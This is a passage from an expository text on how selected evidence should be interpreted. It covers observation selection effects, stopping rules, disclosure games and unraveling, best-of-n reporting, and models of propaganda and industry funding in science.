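2. Those probabilities should assume everything the observer knows about how he came to make the observation.
3. The prisoner knows that he is alive to observe something.
4. Assuming that he is alive, he is certain to find himself alive, whatever the shooters intended.
5. His survival therefore favours neither hypothesis.

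Elliott Sober defended this kind of reasoning in 2004. Leslie, Richard Swinburne and Jonathan Weisberg reject the conclusion. Both sides accept the first premise, and the fourth is trivially true, so the dispute is about what the prisoner may assume. Weisberg would let him assume only conditional facts about what he could not have observed, such as "if they had hit me, I would not be here to see it". That is true whatever the shooters intended, and it does not imply that he is alive, so the fourth premise does not apply.

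Kotzen thinks that this search for the right background facts is misguided. Nobody has a principled place to stop, because "the net brought up a large fish" is also a fact about how the angler made her observation. If she assumes that too, then even a net with a fine mesh gives her no evidence, and by the same trick no observation is ever evidence for anything. His alternative is to treat facts about the process as more evidence. If E is what someone observes and I is how she came to observe it, she should compare hypotheses by

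P(E and I | H) = P(E | I, H) × P(I | H)

The argument for cancelling uses only the first factor. Leaving out the second doesn't affect the result in the angler's case, because she was equally likely to pick up that net whichever pond she was fishing. For the prisoner, the second factor is his chance of surviving, which differs between the hypotheses. If ten shooters fire at random and each has an even chance of missing, he survives one time in 1,024. If they all mean to miss, he is nearly certain to survive, so the likelihood ratio is about 1,000.

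Kotzen gives the angler an assistant to show that the second factor can matter with fish too. The assistant knows what is in the pond and hands her the large-holed net only if the fish are mostly large. Her catch is as inevitable as before, but being handed that net is evidence that the fish are mostly large. He adds that a bystander who watches the execution can surely treat the prisoner's survival as evidence. On the cancelling view, the prisoner and the bystander could see the same thing and have to draw different conclusions.

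Kotzen's answer seems right, and it matches the answer for the two readers of journals. Like the man waiting for one particular study, the prisoner had a real chance of observing nothing. If an observation were guaranteed, the filter would cancel the evidence. For example, in a country with so many executions that some prisoners would survive even random fire, a journalist looking for a survivor to interview would find one whether or not the firing squads generally aimed to miss. Meeting him would therefore give her no evidence either way.

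Philosophers care about the firing squad largely because of the fine-tuning argument, according to which the life-permitting constants of physics are evidence that someone designed the universe. One objection is that nobody could have observed constants that do not permit life. Kotzen concludes that this objection fails for the same reason as the argument about the prisoner. He does not conclude that the fine-tuning argument succeeds, and he leaves open whether the same evidence supports the existence of many universes.

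### Stopping when the data look good

An experimenter who stops as soon as he likes his results seems to be filtering the evidence too. Suppose he is testing the coin that favours either heads or tails by two to one, and he hopes it favours heads. He flips until heads are two ahead of tails, then stops and reports every flip in order.

Getting two more heads than tails gives a likelihood ratio of 4, however many flips it takes. His stopping rule does not change this, because his decision to stop depends only on flips that the receiver can see. Given those flips, the chance that he stops is the same for both coins, so it cancels, as it does under coarsening at random. The ratio is also 4 if we ignore the individual flips and consider only whether the coin ever gets two heads ahead, since a heads-favouring coin is certain to do so and a tails-favouring coin does so with probability 1/4.

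*Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) offers an intuition for this. A rule such as "stop on reaching significance" makes results just past the threshold more common under both hypotheses, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Conservation of expected evidence also limits this experimenter. With the tails-favouring coin, he would have to go on flipping for ever three times out of four. More generally, when two hypotheses each give definite probabilities for the data, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches k in favour of the false one is at most 1/k, whatever stopping rule he uses.

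Another experimenter flips until he gets two heads in a row, then reports only those two flips. A receiver who thinks they were the only flips will again compute a ratio of 4. But either coin is certain to produce two heads in a row eventually, so the true ratio is 1. Both experimenters stopped when the coin did what they wanted, but the first one's report is as strong as it appears because it includes the tails.

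Complete reports can also mislead if whole experiments are missing. If a thousand people try the first experimenter's rule, each flipping the same coin, and only those who get two heads ahead write to the receiver, some letters will arrive whichever way the coin leans. If she reads one without knowing how many others arrived, its ratio of 4 shrinks to almost exactly 1, as it did for the reader of the crowded literature.

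Statisticians took some time to accept that stopping rules can be irrelevant. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) quotes Leonard Savage, an early advocate of Bayesian statistics, on how he changed his mind. When he heard the principle from George Barnard in 1952, he thought it a scandal that a colleague could advance "an idea so patently wrong". He later found it hard to believe that anyone resisted "an idea so patently right". Conventional significance tests depend on the stopping rule because they count results that the experimenter might have obtained but didn't. A researcher who tests after every observation and stops at the first significant result will eventually get one, even if there is no effect. Posterior odds don't depend on the stopping rule, and *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces a proof of this to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961.

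The proof has conditions. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) allows the decision to stop to depend on extraneous things like time and budget, but the stopping rule must not carry its own information about the quantity under study. An experimenter breaks this condition if he stops because of an undisclosed pilot study, since his stopping is then evidence about what the pilot showed. *Safe Testing* (2019) adds that the decision must not depend on future data, and warns about priors chosen to suit a planned sample size. If the experimenter stops early, neither the prior for the planned size nor the prior for the actual size is correct.

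## Senders who can withhold but not forge: what silence means

A seller, unlike a fishing net, chooses his selection rule with the buyer's reaction in mind. If she overlooks missing certificates, he will hide every bad one, but if she assumes the worst about them, he may do better by showing what he has. Each side's best behaviour depends on the other's, so economists look for an equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone. They call the situation a disclosure game if the sender can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

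### How silence unravels

Suppose diamonds come in four equally common grades. An A is worth $400, a B $300, a C $200 and a D $100. Every seller has an appraiser's certificate that states the grade of his stone, and he can either show it or withhold it. Buyers compete, so a stone sells for its average value given what buyers have seen.

If no seller shows a certificate, every stone sells for the overall average of $250. But then the sellers of A and B stones would get more by showing theirs, which would lower the average for the sellers who stay silent.

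| Grades whose sellers stay silent | Price of a stone without a certificate | Sellers who would gain by showing theirs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | $250 | A and B |
| C, D | $150 | C |
| D | $100 | None |

Economists call this unraveling. Buyers and sellers can work through the table before anyone speaks, so it need not take several rounds of trading. Buyers pay a silent seller the average value of all the silent sellers' stones. If those stones differ in grade, the best is worth more than the average, so its owner should show his certificate. Only the D sellers have no reason to, so a buyer who meets a silent seller knows the stone is a D.

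Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both published versions of this argument in 1981. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) describes a salesman whose commission rises with the amount he sells. He may be as vague as he likes, but what he says must be true. For example, the owner of an A could say that his stone is "grade C or better". The buyer should conclude that it is a C, because the owner of anything better would have made a stronger claim. Milgrom uses the term "extreme skepticism" for a buyer's assumption that the facts are as bad as the seller's words allow.

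Milgrom's proof, which he says is essentially Grossman's, covers all such vague statements at once. In terms of diamond prices, it runs as follows:

1. A seller can always prove his exact grade, so whatever he chooses to say instead must get him at least the true value of his stone.
2. Buyers reason correctly, so the price after any statement is the average value of the stones whose sellers make that statement. Averaged over all sellers, the price is therefore the average value of a stone, $250.
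3. If no seller gets less than his stone is worth and the averages are equal, no seller can get more than it is worth either. Every stone sells for its true value, as it would if every seller showed his certificate.

The second step applies conservation of expected evidence to prices instead of probabilities. The seller cannot gain on average from what he says, and he cannot lose in any particular case because he can always prove the truth.

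The buyer might also ignore everything the seller says, which leaves the seller no reason to say anything useful. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither of them could do better by changing alone. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to act in her own interest after every report she might hear, including a precise one she did not expect.

### What the argument assumes

The buyer learns everything about the stone from a seller who would prefer to hide most of it. This surprising result depends on four assumptions:

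- The buyer knows that the seller has the evidence.
- The seller can show it for free.
- The buyer knows what the seller wants her to believe.
- Both of them reason correctly, and each expects the other to.

Milgrom acknowledges that the first one is demanding. He writes that the buyer can in effect verify not only facts about the product but also statements like "I have reported everything I know."

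The third assumption matters because the buyer has to know whether a silent agent is more likely to be hiding a good grade or a bad one. Suppose an agent has the certificate, and the buyer cannot tell whether the owner hired him to raise the price or a rival bidder hired him to lower it. If the two are equally likely, there is an equilibrium in which the owner's agents show A and B and hide C and D, while the rival's agents do the reverse. Half of the agents then stay silent, and all four grades are equally common among them. The buyer therefore learns nothing about the grade from silence, the price when an agent is silent stays at $250, and neither kind of agent wants to change.

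Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, examine a less obvious assumption, that a sender gains by separating himself from worse ones. In one of their examples, the sender is a buyer who can prove to a monopolist how much his product is worth to her. If she proves that it is worth $80, he will charge her $80, and she will gain nothing. No buyer can profit from revealing exactly what the product is worth to her, so silence need not unravel. Ali and colleagues find that such games have equilibria with full disclosure, partial disclosure and none, and that these equilibria can come as close as we like to any outcome the sender could achieve by committing to a design in advance.

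The same problem arises when people buy health insurance. In 2008 the US Congress prohibited health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results, partly out of concern that if people were allowed to disclose their results, they would in practice have to. In the model of Ali and colleagues, which has a single insurer, allowing customers to disclose can make them better or worse off, depending on the equilibrium.

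### When the seller may have nothing to show

A seller may be silent because he has no certificate. Milgrom mentioned in 1981 that one could let the amount of evidence vary without the buyer being able to check it, but he did not explore the idea. Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) later explored it.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the price equals the quality the buyer expects. Half of the sellers, regardless of quality, have a certificate that states the quality exactly. The others have no certificate and cannot prove that they have none. A seller with a certificate shows it if the quality is at least some threshold t, and otherwise keeps quiet.

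Two groups of sellers are then silent. Those without certificates are 1/2 of all sellers, and their average quality is 1/2. Those hiding a certificate are t/2 of all sellers, and their average quality is also t/2, because their goods are spread evenly between 0 and t. The average quality behind silence is therefore

(1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2(1 + t))

A seller exactly at the threshold must get the same price either way, so this average has to equal t. Multiplying out gives

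t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414

A seller with a certified quality of 0.40 would get 0.40 by showing his certificate and 0.414 by staying silent, so he stays silent. In the original argument, sellers like him would be exposed once better sellers left the silent group. Here, half of all sellers have no certificate to show and stay silent whatever the price. Their average quality of 0.5 keeps up the price that silent sellers get.

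Silence is therefore only mildly bad news. About 71 per cent of sellers are silent, and of those, 71 per cent have no certificate and 29 per cent are hiding one. Silence lowers the buyer's expectation of quality from 0.5 to 0.414. The other 29 per cent of sellers show a certificate, and their average quality is 0.707. The weighted average of the two expectations is still 0.5.

This buyer would be wrong to assume the worst. If she offered silent sellers nothing, every seller with a certificate would show it, and the only silent sellers would be those without one, whose goods are worth 0.5 on average. If she instead treated silence as uninformative, she would offer 0.5, and every seller with a certificate below 0.5 would hide it. The silent sellers' goods would then be worth about 0.417 on average, so she would overpay by about 0.08.

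More generally, if a share q of sellers have no certificate, the threshold is √q/(1 + √q), and a share √q of all sellers stay silent.

| Sellers with no certificate | Threshold for showing one | Sellers who stay silent | Silent sellers who are hiding a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 10% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even if only one seller in a hundred has no certificate, one in ten stays silent, because sellers who withhold a certificate can pass for the few who have none. The buyer needs some estimate of q before she can interpret silence. A missing certificate is a bad sign in a trade where nearly everyone gets one, but it becomes weaker evidence as certificates become rarer, and is almost no evidence when few sellers get them.

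In other cases, the buyer knows that the seller has some evidence but not how much. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund, which trades with its own money for a while before it seeks outside investors. The investors do not know when this period began, so the manager can start the fund's record at a flattering point, though she cannot drop bad weeks from the middle. However long a record she shows, the investors can never rule out earlier losses.

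In Jiang's model each week's return is either high or low, and the evidence depends only on how many more high weeks there are than low ones. In equilibrium the manager sometimes includes earlier weeks that make her record look worse, even though starting the record where that difference is greatest would seem better for her. If every manager whose recent weeks were mostly low showed no record, investors would think very badly of a fund with no record, and a manager with only slightly more low weeks than high ones would do better to show everything. So managers with poor records are divided among several different reports, and investors respond to a record that includes early losses just as they would to one that leaves them out.

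### When showing the evidence is expensive

Now suppose every seller has a certificate again, but showing it costs him c, perhaps because he has to pay someone to authenticate it. Quality is uniform from 0 to 1, and sellers below some threshold t stay silent, so the average quality of silent sellers is t/2. A seller at the threshold gets t − c by showing his certificate and t/2 by staying silent. Setting these equal gives t = 2c, so a cost of 0.1 keeps the worst fifth of sellers silent. Silence is worse news here than when half the sellers had no certificate, because every silent seller has quality below the threshold.

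*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines this case with the previous one. Each sender has a disclosure cost that the receiver cannot see, and the model represents a sender with no evidence as one whose cost is infinite. If the cost is zero for everyone, the model reduces to that of Grossman and Milgrom.

They also correct the common claim that disclosure costs always make senders withhold evidence. With the four grades of diamond and a disclosure cost of $60, there are two equilibria. If buyers assume that a silent seller has a D, they pay him $100. The owner of a C then shows his certificate, since he keeps $140 after the cost, and buyers learn every grade. If buyers instead assume that a silent seller has either a C or a D, they pay $150, so the owner of a C stays silent and their assumption is again correct.

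Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the second kind of equilibrium is more plausible. If buyers read silence as "C or D", sellers of C and D stones would both gain and only they would stay silent, so buyers have reason to accept that reading. The model also accounts for companies that publish bad news. Many of the earnings forecasts in their sample were worse than investors had expected. A company with a fixed, known disclosure cost would not announce bad news, but costs that vary between companies can explain such forecasts, especially if some companies risk a lawsuit by staying silent.

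### A laboratory test

The assumption that everyone reasons correctly is hard to test in a market, where a silent seller may have no evidence or may want to avoid the cost of disclosing it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, removed those explanations by running a disclosure game in a laboratory. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it truthfully or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guess was high, and both knew this. If the unraveling argument holds, senders will show every number from 2 upwards, and receivers will guess 1 when they see nothing.

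The game did not unravel completely. Senders disclosed favourable numbers but withheld unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and those who expected generous guesses withheld more, so hiding low numbers was a sensible response to these receivers. The receivers' guesses were closely related to their own stated beliefs, which suggests that they really did overestimate silent senders' numbers and were not just guessing carelessly.

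Enough trusting receivers can stop the unraveling. Suppose a share n of receivers treat silence as uninformative and guess 3, the average of all five numbers, while the others guess 1. A silent sender can then expect an average guess of 3n + (1 − n), or 1 + 2n, which is more than 2 if n is above one half. In that case, if senders are paid in proportion to the guess, those with a 2 should stay silent too, even though many receivers understand the game.

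The receivers were too trusting when they played without repeated feedback. This condition matters because someone who regularly learns what silent senders were hiding can correct her guesses without working through the argument for unraveling. Someone who buys only one diamond in her life can't learn this way, and she may never find out its grade.

### Two senders who want opposite things

A speaker's opponent can protect a receiver who does not understand selection. In the earlier coin example, a speaker who got only three heads in ten flips could report just those three, and a naive receiver would give the heads-favouring coin a probability of 8/9. Suppose a second speaker also saw the flips, wants her to believe in the other coin, and reports the seven tails. She updates on those just as naively and lowers that probability to 1/17, which is correct because the two speakers have together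 shown her every flip.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when competition has this effect. They found that a decision-maker may not need competition if she reasons strategically and is well informed about the question and the parties' preferences, because she can then rely on unraveling. If she lacks that knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally enough, but she needs less of both if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

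The reason is clearest in a dispute about a single quantity, such as damages. Suppose both parties can prove the right amount and the judge believes whatever they prove. If she is about to award too much, the defendant will prove the right amount, and if she is about to award too little, the plaintiff will. She doesn't need to draw any conclusion from silence, or even to know what either party wants, because for every wrong decision she might make, someone prefers the right one and can prove it.

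This is a good argument for letting both sides of a lawsuit present evidence. Whether it works in a particular case depends on the question, the parties and what they know.

Two opponents may both withhold relevant evidence when a question has more than two sides. Suppose a planning inquiry must choose between a northern, a central and a southern route for a new road. A village on the northern route and another on the southern route each present evidence against the route that would affect them, and nobody lives on the central one. If both villages know that the central route floods, neither has any reason to mention it, because both prefer the central route to their own, even though they disagree about north versus south.

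Opposing parties can also share an interest in hiding something. Two drug companies might go to court over whose painkiller works better, when both drugs have the same dangerous side effect. Each company would bring up a side effect that only its rival's drug had, but neither gains from revealing one that both drugs share.

Organisations have more control than a court over whom they consult. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) considers a manager who relies on interested agents for information, and recommends consulting agents with opposed interests publicly, one after another. This is the only minimal arrangement that is both robust to collusion and efficient, meaning that everyone does as well as if the manager knew everything.

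Competition also fails to bring out facts that neither side has. If a fire destroyed the only copy of a contract, both parties may be silent about its terms because they cannot prove them. The judge's task is harder when one side is more likely than the other to have the evidence. Suppose a worker sues her employer, and the fair award is equally likely to be any fraction of her claim. The probability of having records that would prove the fair award is 0.9 for the employer and, independently, 0.1 for the worker. When neither side proves anything, a naive judge awards half the claim.

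Knowing this, the worker produces her records only if they support more than half, and the employer produces his only if they support less. When both are silent, the fair award is above half in nine cases out of ten, because the employer could usually have proved a lower figure, and it averages 0.70 of the claim. A judge who understands this should award more than half, but the parties will then adjust what they show, and the equilibrium award is 0.75. The naive judge's award of half would be right on average if both sides were equally likely to have the records, but the employer is much more likely to have them, which makes his silence much more suspicious.

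Even a complete set of facts may leave room for argument about what they show. *Adversarial Decision Making* models a court that must choose between two interpretations of the evidence, one from each party, and cannot perfectly judge which is more likely to be right. An interpretation further from the most likely one is less likely to win but benefits its party more if it does. The resulting decisions are biased, even though both sides argue before the same court from the same evidence.

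## Senders who show the best of many

A seller with one certificate can only show it or hide it, but a drug company that has run twenty trials can choose which true result to show.

### The best of n results

Suppose a sender has n independent results and shows the highest. Let F(x) be the probability that a single result is no higher than x. The highest is no higher than x only if all n of them are, so

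P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

The receiver has to use F(x)ⁿ instead of F(x) under each hypothesis she is comparing, which requires some idea of n.

Suppose a test comes out positive 80 per cent of the time if a hypothesis is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. One sender announces a single test in advance and reports whatever it shows. A positive result from him has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.05 = 16. Another sender runs 20 independent tests without saying so and shows one positive result if he gets any. If the hypothesis is true, he is practically certain to get one. If it is false, all 20 tests are negative with probability 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so he has a positive result to show 64 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.64, or about 1.56. Starting from even odds, the first sender's positive result should raise the receiver's probability to 94 per cent and the second's to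 61 per cent.

Often she does not know which kind of sender she is dealing with. If the two are equally likely, the ratio for a positive report is

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.64) ≈ 2.6

She has to average the probabilities before dividing them. Averaging the two ratios would give 8.8, which is much too high, because the sender who runs 20 tests produces 93 per cent of the positive reports when the hypothesis is false. Even if only one sender in ten runs 20 tests, the ratio falls from 16 to 7.5.

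The receiver can also ask for more than one positive result. A sender who runs 20 tests of a false hypothesis gets at least three positives only 7.5 per cent of the time, so three positives from him have a likelihood ratio of about 13. That is much lower than the 16³ = 4,096 a naive receiver would compute, but higher than the 1.56 for a single positive. Three positives from a sender who runs 200 tests would again be almost no evidence.

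### How much choice to allow

A receiver who sets the rules could give the sender no choice about what to disclose. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, studied a sender who can prove only part of what he knows. They showed that under certain circumstances, rules that limit his choice make his disclosures more informative.

Giving the sender some choice over which result to show can be better than giving him none. Suppose he may run the same test a fixed number of times and show one result. The receiver starts at even odds and accepts the hypothesis if the result he shows her is positive.

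| Tests he may choose from | Accepts a false hypothesis | Rejects a true one | Wrong overall | Likelihood ratio of a positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 12.5% | 16 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 4% | 6.9% | 9.8 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.8% | 7.5% | 7.0 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.03% | 11.3% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 64.2% | almost 0% | 32.1% | 1.56 |

When the sender can choose which test to report, a positive report is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, but the lack of one is stronger evidence against it, because a true hypothesis rarely fails twice in a row. If accepting a false hypothesis is as bad as rejecting a true one, the receiver does best by letting the sender choose between two tests. She needs to be able to enforce that limit, though, because if he secretly runs another 18 tests, she is in the situation shown in the bottom row of the table.

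### When the best result is more informative than a random one

So far the receiver has learned only whether a test was positive. Selection can help her much more if she sees the score itself. Suppose a test is positive when its score exceeds 1.64. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 if the hypothesis is false or 2.49 if it is true. This gives the familiar 5 per cent chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is false and 80 per cent chance if it is true.

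Now suppose the sender shows the best of 20 scores, and the receiver knows it. She can raise her cutoff to 2.80. If the hypothesis is false, the best of 20 exceeds that cutoff only 5 per cent of the time, so she accepts false hypotheses no more often than she would with a single random score. If the hypothesis is true, the best score exceeds the cutoff more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, worked out when this happens by comparing a receiver who sees a fixed number of random results with one who sees the same number of results, chosen as the highest from a larger set. The answer depends on the shape of the noise. The best of 20 normal scores is higher than a typical score but varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.53 instead of 1. The receiver can subtract the expected inflation to get a more precise measurement.

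Exponential noise has a thicker upper tail, and with it selection hurts the receiver. Suppose the true level is either 0 or 1, and the noise can only add to it, by 1 on average. A score below 1 then proves that the level is 0. If the level is 0, a random score falls below 1 about 63 per cent of the time, but the best of 20 scores does so only about once in ten thousand times, so the receiver almost never gets this proof. If the two levels are equally likely at the start, the receiver's error rate is 18 per cent with a random score and 32 per cent with the best of 20.

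Between the two lies the Gumbel distribution, F(ε) = exp(−e^(−ε)), for which selection makes no difference. Raising it to the power k gives

F(ε)ᵏ = exp(−k e^(−ε)) = F(ε − log k)

This is the same curve moved up by log k, so the receiver can subtract log k, and the selection neither helps nor hurts her. More generally, for a single reported score with additive noise, the effect of selection depends on the shape of log(−log F), where F is the noise's distribution function. This function is a straight line for the Gumbel distribution. If it curves downward, as it does for normal noise, giving the sender a larger set to choose from always helps the receiver, and if it curves upward, a larger set always hurts her.

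Di Tillio and colleagues find that when noise is normally distributed, the receiver gains from seeing the best of several results but loses from seeing one picked at random from those above a fixed threshold. Readers face the second kind of selection when journals publish only significant findings.

The theory can be applied to exams. In the French *agrégation*, a competitive exam for teaching posts, candidates draw two subjects at random and present whichever they prefer. An examiner short of time may learn more from a candidate's better subject than from one picked at random. For a similar reason, a receiver who finds it hard work to read evidence may gain by refusing to look at more than one result. If the sender could show everything, he would have to, by the unraveling argument, and she would have to read it all. If he may show only one result, he has a reason to collect many, and when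 collecting them is easy enough, she gets a very informative result while reading only one. Some of his effort may be wasted, and with Gumbel noise all of it is, because she discounts exactly what he gained by searching.

All of this assumes that the receiver knows how many results the sender had. In a 2018 draft, Di Tillio and colleagues consider a receiver who thinks the sender is equally likely to have had one result or two. With normal noise, she often still does better than with a random result, unless she was strongly inclined to accept from the start. They also consider a receiver who doesn't suspect selection. Suppose that, with a random result, her cutoff gives her a 20 per cent chance of accepting a false hypothesis and the same chance of rejecting a true one. If the sender secretly shows the better of two results, those chances become 36 per cent and 4 per cent. The changes cancel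 exactly if the two mistakes matter equally to her. But as the number of hidden results grows, she ends up accepting everything.

Receivers may not correct for selection as well as the theory requires. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment based on this model. Players acting as researchers behaved as predicted, but those acting as evaluators deviated significantly from the predictions. The players acting as researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

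### A group that filters its own evidence

A receiver with many senders can't assume that their selections will cancel out, because the senders may all select in the same direction, even if each is as honest as her situation allows. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis worries more about such groups than about one person who reports only heads, whose reports will look different from everyone else's.

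Davis's model has two political factions, the Blues and the Greens. A roll of a three-sided die makes each fact blue, green or grey. Blue facts are easy to use in support of the Blues, green facts in support of the Greens, and grey facts are of no use to either. Nobody needs to say anything false, and people can report any facts they like. But if someone in a Green city reports more than one blue fact for every three green ones, her neighbours take her for a secret Blue and punish her, for example by denying her promotions.

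Suppose nine facts bear on a decision, three of each colour. Davis measures the quality of the decision by the entropy of the discussion, which is highest when people mention every fact equally often.

- If people discuss all nine facts equally, the quality is log₂ 9, or 3.17.
- Green partisans discuss only the green and grey facts, for a quality of log₂ 6, or 2.58.
- Careful people who obey the 3:1 limit report all the green and grey facts and one blue fact each. They do not all pick the same one, so every blue fact comes up, but only a third as often as the others. The quality is 3.03.

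The careful group does much better than the partisans by this measure. But a newcomer who believes that the group simply speaks the truth will hear three green facts for every blue one, when there are equal numbers of each. She will probably also be puzzled by the hostility she meets if she reports facts in their true proportions.

If she knew the limit, she could correct for this by counting each mention of a blue fact three times. This would fail among the partisans, who never mention blue facts. Davis therefore recommends that people who filter what they say tell their listeners how, if they can do so safely, and concludes that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". One commenter pointed out that this is hard to keep up because taboos change, and announcing that one avoids a topic is most dangerous just as the topic becomes controversial.

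Entropy is a questionable measure of the damage. Another reader objected that it gives six honest rolls the same score as six facts left after somebody has hidden all the blue ones, although those facts are less useful. Davis also asks readers to be sceptical of the model's invented assumptions, since picking them to make filtering look bad would itself be an example of the problem. The conclusion that shared incentives do not average out seems sound even without the numbers, because adding speakers who obey the same limit leaves the ratio at 3:1.

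### Choosing which studies to publicise

In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It emphasised research that favoured the industry, much of it by independent scientists. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated this strategy to see whether it could work without any bad science.

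In one model, scientists compare two treatments. They know that treatment A succeeds half the time. Treatment B succeeds slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time, but the scientists know only that it is either a little better than A or a little worse. Those who think B is better try it on n patients each round. They share the results with their neighbours in a network, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Policy makers do no research. They start out doubting B and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and shows every policy maker only those in which B did badly.

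Weatherall and colleagues ran the simulation about a thousand times for each combination of settings, with 4 to 50 scientists, 1 to 1,000 patients per study and success rates for B from 51 to 70 per cent. For many of these combinations, in the runs where the scientists correctly settled on B, the policy makers were by then nearly certain that A was better. Without the propagandist, the policy makers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'.

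The strategy depends on a supply of genuine studies that came out the wrong way by chance. If B works 55 per cent of the time, it will work for fewer than half the patients in about 26 per cent of 10-patient studies, 13 per cent of 100-patient studies, and fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-patient studies. So the propagandist did worse when studies were larger or B's advantage was greater. Policy makers also did better when they listened to more scientists. Adding scientists they did not listen to often made them do worse, because it gave the propagandist more studies to choose from.

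In a second version, the propagandist funds his own studies and publishes only those that favour A. With a fixed budget, he should make the studies as small as possible. If he can afford 1,000 patients, he could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish only the failures, about 450 of them, so that B never seems to work. One large study would probably give him nothing to publish. Weatherall and colleagues argue that publicising other people's results is often the better strategy, because it is cheaper and less risky, and a large field working on a hard problem produces plenty of misleading results anyway.

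They also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had reported two results at random. Balanced reporting did not give them more accurate beliefs than random reporting in any setting.

The policy makers in this model are Bayesian only in a limited sense, because they update on each study as if nobody had selected it. In the main version they can even count a study twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing the double counting weakened the propagandist but did not change the overall pattern. Knowing the propagandist's selection rule would change much more. Suppose a policy maker knows that 20 scientists each tried B on 10 patients, and that the propagandist passes on every study in which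 B succeeded fewer than five times. She should expect about five such studies if B is better and about ten if it is worse. If exactly five arrive, their number alone favours B by about 15 to 1, because she can infer that B succeeded at least five times in each of the other 15, as one can infer the tails from a complete list of heads. A real policy maker seldom knows how many studies there were, so the simulation is a better guide to what happens to someone who does not ask how the evidence was selected.

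### Choosing which scientists to fund

Reading every study would defeat this propagandist, but it would not help against a sponsor who influences which studies exist. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so some cardiologists thought drugs to suppress it would save lives. Researchers around Bernard Lown at Harvard were cautious and tested such drugs by counting deaths, which takes years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became more regular, which takes days or weeks.

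Drug companies funded the second group. Its members published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became standard. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate the drugs had killed tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of people. Morganroth had held the same views before he received any industry money, so the companies didn't need to corrupt him.

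Holman and Bruner built a model to test whether selection alone could have this effect, without funding influencing anyone's judgement even unconsciously. In it, 20 researchers compare two options, A and B, by running trials and sharing the results. A is better, with an average success rate of 0.50 against 0.45 for B. But researchers measure success differently, so each has their own success rates for A and B, drawn from around these averages, and some honestly use methods that make B look better. At the start, each runs between 50 and 100 trials per round. From time to time one leaves, and a newcomer adopts the method of an existing researcher, most likely a productive one.

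The sponsor wants people to believe in B. It funds every researcher whose method gives B a success rate above 0.48, and the money pays for 20 or 100 extra trials per researcher in each round. With 100 extra trials, a researcher who used to run 75 now runs 175. She therefore contributes more than twice as much evidence as before and is more than twice as likely to pass on her method to any given newcomer.

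Funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on A, and more funding made it less likely still. Nobody in the model changes her method or hides a result. The sponsor has no effect if all the researchers use the same method, because it then has nothing to choose between. Differences in method were harmful even without a sponsor, since some groups still settled on B.

A receiver who collects every trial from this group and corrects for publication bias will still be misled, because the selection took place before anyone ran the trials. She would need to know how the researchers measured success, and why that method became common. The model also fits a puzzling pattern in medicine. *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias* (Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, 2023) reports that industry-sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do, yet reviewers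 rate their methods at least as highly.

Public funding does not automatically solve the problem. When Holman and Bruner added a public agency that rewards the most productive researchers, the bias got worse, because the sponsor's money had already made the researchers it favoured productive. The agency helped if it ignored industry-funded trials when judging productivity. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could identify those trials, because researchers disclose their funding unreliably. They also doubt that a sponsor could know each researcher's success rate in advance, so in their model the sponsor learns from experience whom to fund. The sponsor still turned the group towards the wrong conclusion, and did so more easily when the researchers' methods differed more. A public agency that gave out grants at random seemed to counteract the sponsor effectively, and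 it did not need to know who had taken industry money.

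## Senders who design the investigation: Bayesian persuasion

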